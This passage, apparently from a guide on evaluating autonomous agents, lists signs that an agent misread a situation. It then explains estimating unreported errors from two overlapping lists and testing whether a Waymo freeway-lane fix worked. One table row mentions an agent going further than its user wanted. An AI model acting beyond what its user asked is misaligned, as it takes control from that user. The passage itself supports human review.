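| A person repeats a signal or makes it bigger | The agent missed or misread it the first time |
| Someone blocks the agent or takes control | The agent was about to do something they didn't want |
| The agent starts to act, then turns back | It noticed important evidence late |
| Everyone nearby waits, but the agent goes | It missed something that they understood |
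| A user restores a file or types "stop" | The agent went further than the user wanted |

None of these events proves a mistake. Someone may repeat a wave out of habit or restore a file after changing their mind. A person should review at least a sample of each kind.

An agent can't log a signal it didn't notice, so reviewers also need to check randomly chosen recordings in which it reported nothing unusual. Reports from outsiders help too, as the Austin school district's records did with the buses.

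Comparing two lists of misread signals gives an estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose a company's reviewers find 40 misread signals, the public reports 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The reviewers found half of the cases the public reported, so they may have found about half of all cases, which would make a total of about 80. The two lists contain 50 different cases, leaving about 30 that nobody has found. The true number is probably higher, because obvious mistakes are more likely to appear on both lists.

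### Checking that a fix works

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November 2026 to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

Testers should replay the original incidents to check a fix, but that isn't enough, because engineers may have fixed only those exact scenes. Testers should also create new scenes that keep the cause of the mistake and change everything else, such as the spacing of the cones, the curve of the road and the light. They should hide some of these scenes from the engineers until the fix is ready.

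A fix can also overcorrect. If engineers teach a car to remember an officer's raised hand after a van hides her, the car might keep waiting after she has walked away. Tests of the fix should include scenes where the instruction has ended. Testers should also rerun the older tests, since an update can introduce new faults, as Waymo's did with school buses.

Even then, it takes time to find out whether a fix works on the road. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents in the 37 days up to the update, or about one every 4.6 days. If the update had changed nothing, there would still have been about a 52% chance of three days without an incident. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 weeks to show that it had fallen by 90%.

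These estimates assume that the cars drive as far on freeways as before and that incidents are independent. Neither assumption is safe, because Waymo has paused driverless freeway trips and several cars can enter the same closure. Until driverless freeway trips resume, Waymo will have to rely on simulation and supervised driving.
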